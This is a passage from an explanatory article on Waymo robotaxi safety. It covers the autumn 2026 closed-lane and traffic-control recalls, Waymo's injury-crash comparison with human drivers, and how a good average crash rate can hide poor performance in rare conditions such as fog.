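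This fits Cummings's prediction that engineers who fix one set of examples will keep encountering others, since every closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles. But nobody has published the cause of the autumn incidents. In another November incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. It had probably detected the police cars, since it was trying to pass them. If so, it did not recognize what they were doing, which a list of objects with positions and speeds does not include.

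Waymo reported no collisions in the eleven autumn incidents, but eleven is too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each entry into a closed lane carried the same independent chance of a collision, this record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 24%.

The other recall filed on 19 November concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. If the obstruction hid the officer from the sensors, the failure resembles the Cruise crash, in which the software lost track of a person it had detected moments before. An officer's instruction still applies while the officer is hidden from view. Waymo had completed the software fix on 6 November.

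Waymo's school-bus remedy may not have worked. The company finished installing it in November 2025, but NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened afterward. In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into why.

### Waymo's safety record

Despite these failures, there is a large body of evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

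| Crashes over the same distance | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo excludes freeways, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most because crash rates vary a good deal within a city. It counts every crash in which its car made contact while in service, regardless of who was at fault.

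Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

Waymo did this analysis of its own cars, but the crash reports are mandatory, the data are public, and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers. IIHS independently reached a similar result, finding 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The second figure varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

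The comparison has limits. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so the comparison does not show how Waymo would do against an attentive driver in a new one. None of the cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

The figures also measure harm, not how well the cars perceive their surroundings. A car can misread a scene and still avoid a crash because it was driving slowly, a remote worker helped, or someone else swerved. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the totals do not separate those in which the Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle from those in which it was rear-ended. Some of these crashes could have started when the Waymo car braked for a false detection.

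### How a good average can hide a dangerous condition

A low overall crash rate and a brittle perception system are compatible, because a rare condition contributes little to an average. Suppose some condition, such as dense fog, makes up 1% of Waymo's miles, or 2.7 million, and that the cars have had no serious failure in it. If such failures happen at random at a rate of *λ* per million miles, the chance of seeing none is

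e^(−2.7*λ*).

The probability of seeing no serious failures in the condition falls to 5% when *λ* is about 1.1 per million miles. A perfect record therefore rules out only rates above that, at 95% confidence.

If "serious failure" means a crash with a serious injury or death, that limit is about five times the human average of 0.21 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers also do worse in fog, so the fair comparison is with their crash rate in fog, but public traffic counts are annual totals that do not separate miles by weather.

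Even at the limit, fog would add only about three serious crashes to Waymo's total, raising it from three to about six. Human drivers would be expected to have 58, so that would still be a 90% reduction. It would be hard to tell from the average that in fog the cars were five times as dangerous as a typical driver.

Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles in the condition with a perfect record to rule out a rate above 0.21. If the condition remained at 1% of its driving, it would have to drive 1.4 billion miles in total.

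The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway failures. Even if it included freeways, entering a closed lane without a collision would not count as a crash.

### Restricting where and when cars drive

Much of a robotaxi's safety comes from limiting which roads it uses. Taking the cars off freeways was the right response when they repeatedly entered roadworks. But the software may be just as likely to misread a row of cones as before, and that weakness matters again once the restriction ends. Waymo imposed and then lifted such a restriction between May and October 2026.

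Some conditions are also difficult to exclude. Companies can enter planned roadworks on a map, as Waymo began to do more thoroughly after its spring incidents, but a crash can close a lane within minutes. The car must then recognise the closure to avoid it, and its ability to do so is in doubt. A city taxi service can avoid freeways, but not school buses or police officers directing traffic.

Driver-assistance systems have much looser restrictions because the owner decides when to use them. BlueCruise was steering hands-free through the Philadelphia work zone at 27 miles per hour over the limit. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers use the system without automatic speed control that follows the posted limit, and for letting them switch off emergency braking.

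A restricted fleet's safety record applies only to the places and conditions it has driven in. Millions of miles on dry surface streets are weak evidence of safety on freeways, where speeds are higher, or in snow, where the lidar may ice over. Waymo's downloadable mileage data is broken down by location. If Waymo also separated the miles by weather, light and roadworks, outsiders could see in which conditions the cars had driven enough to support a claim of safety.
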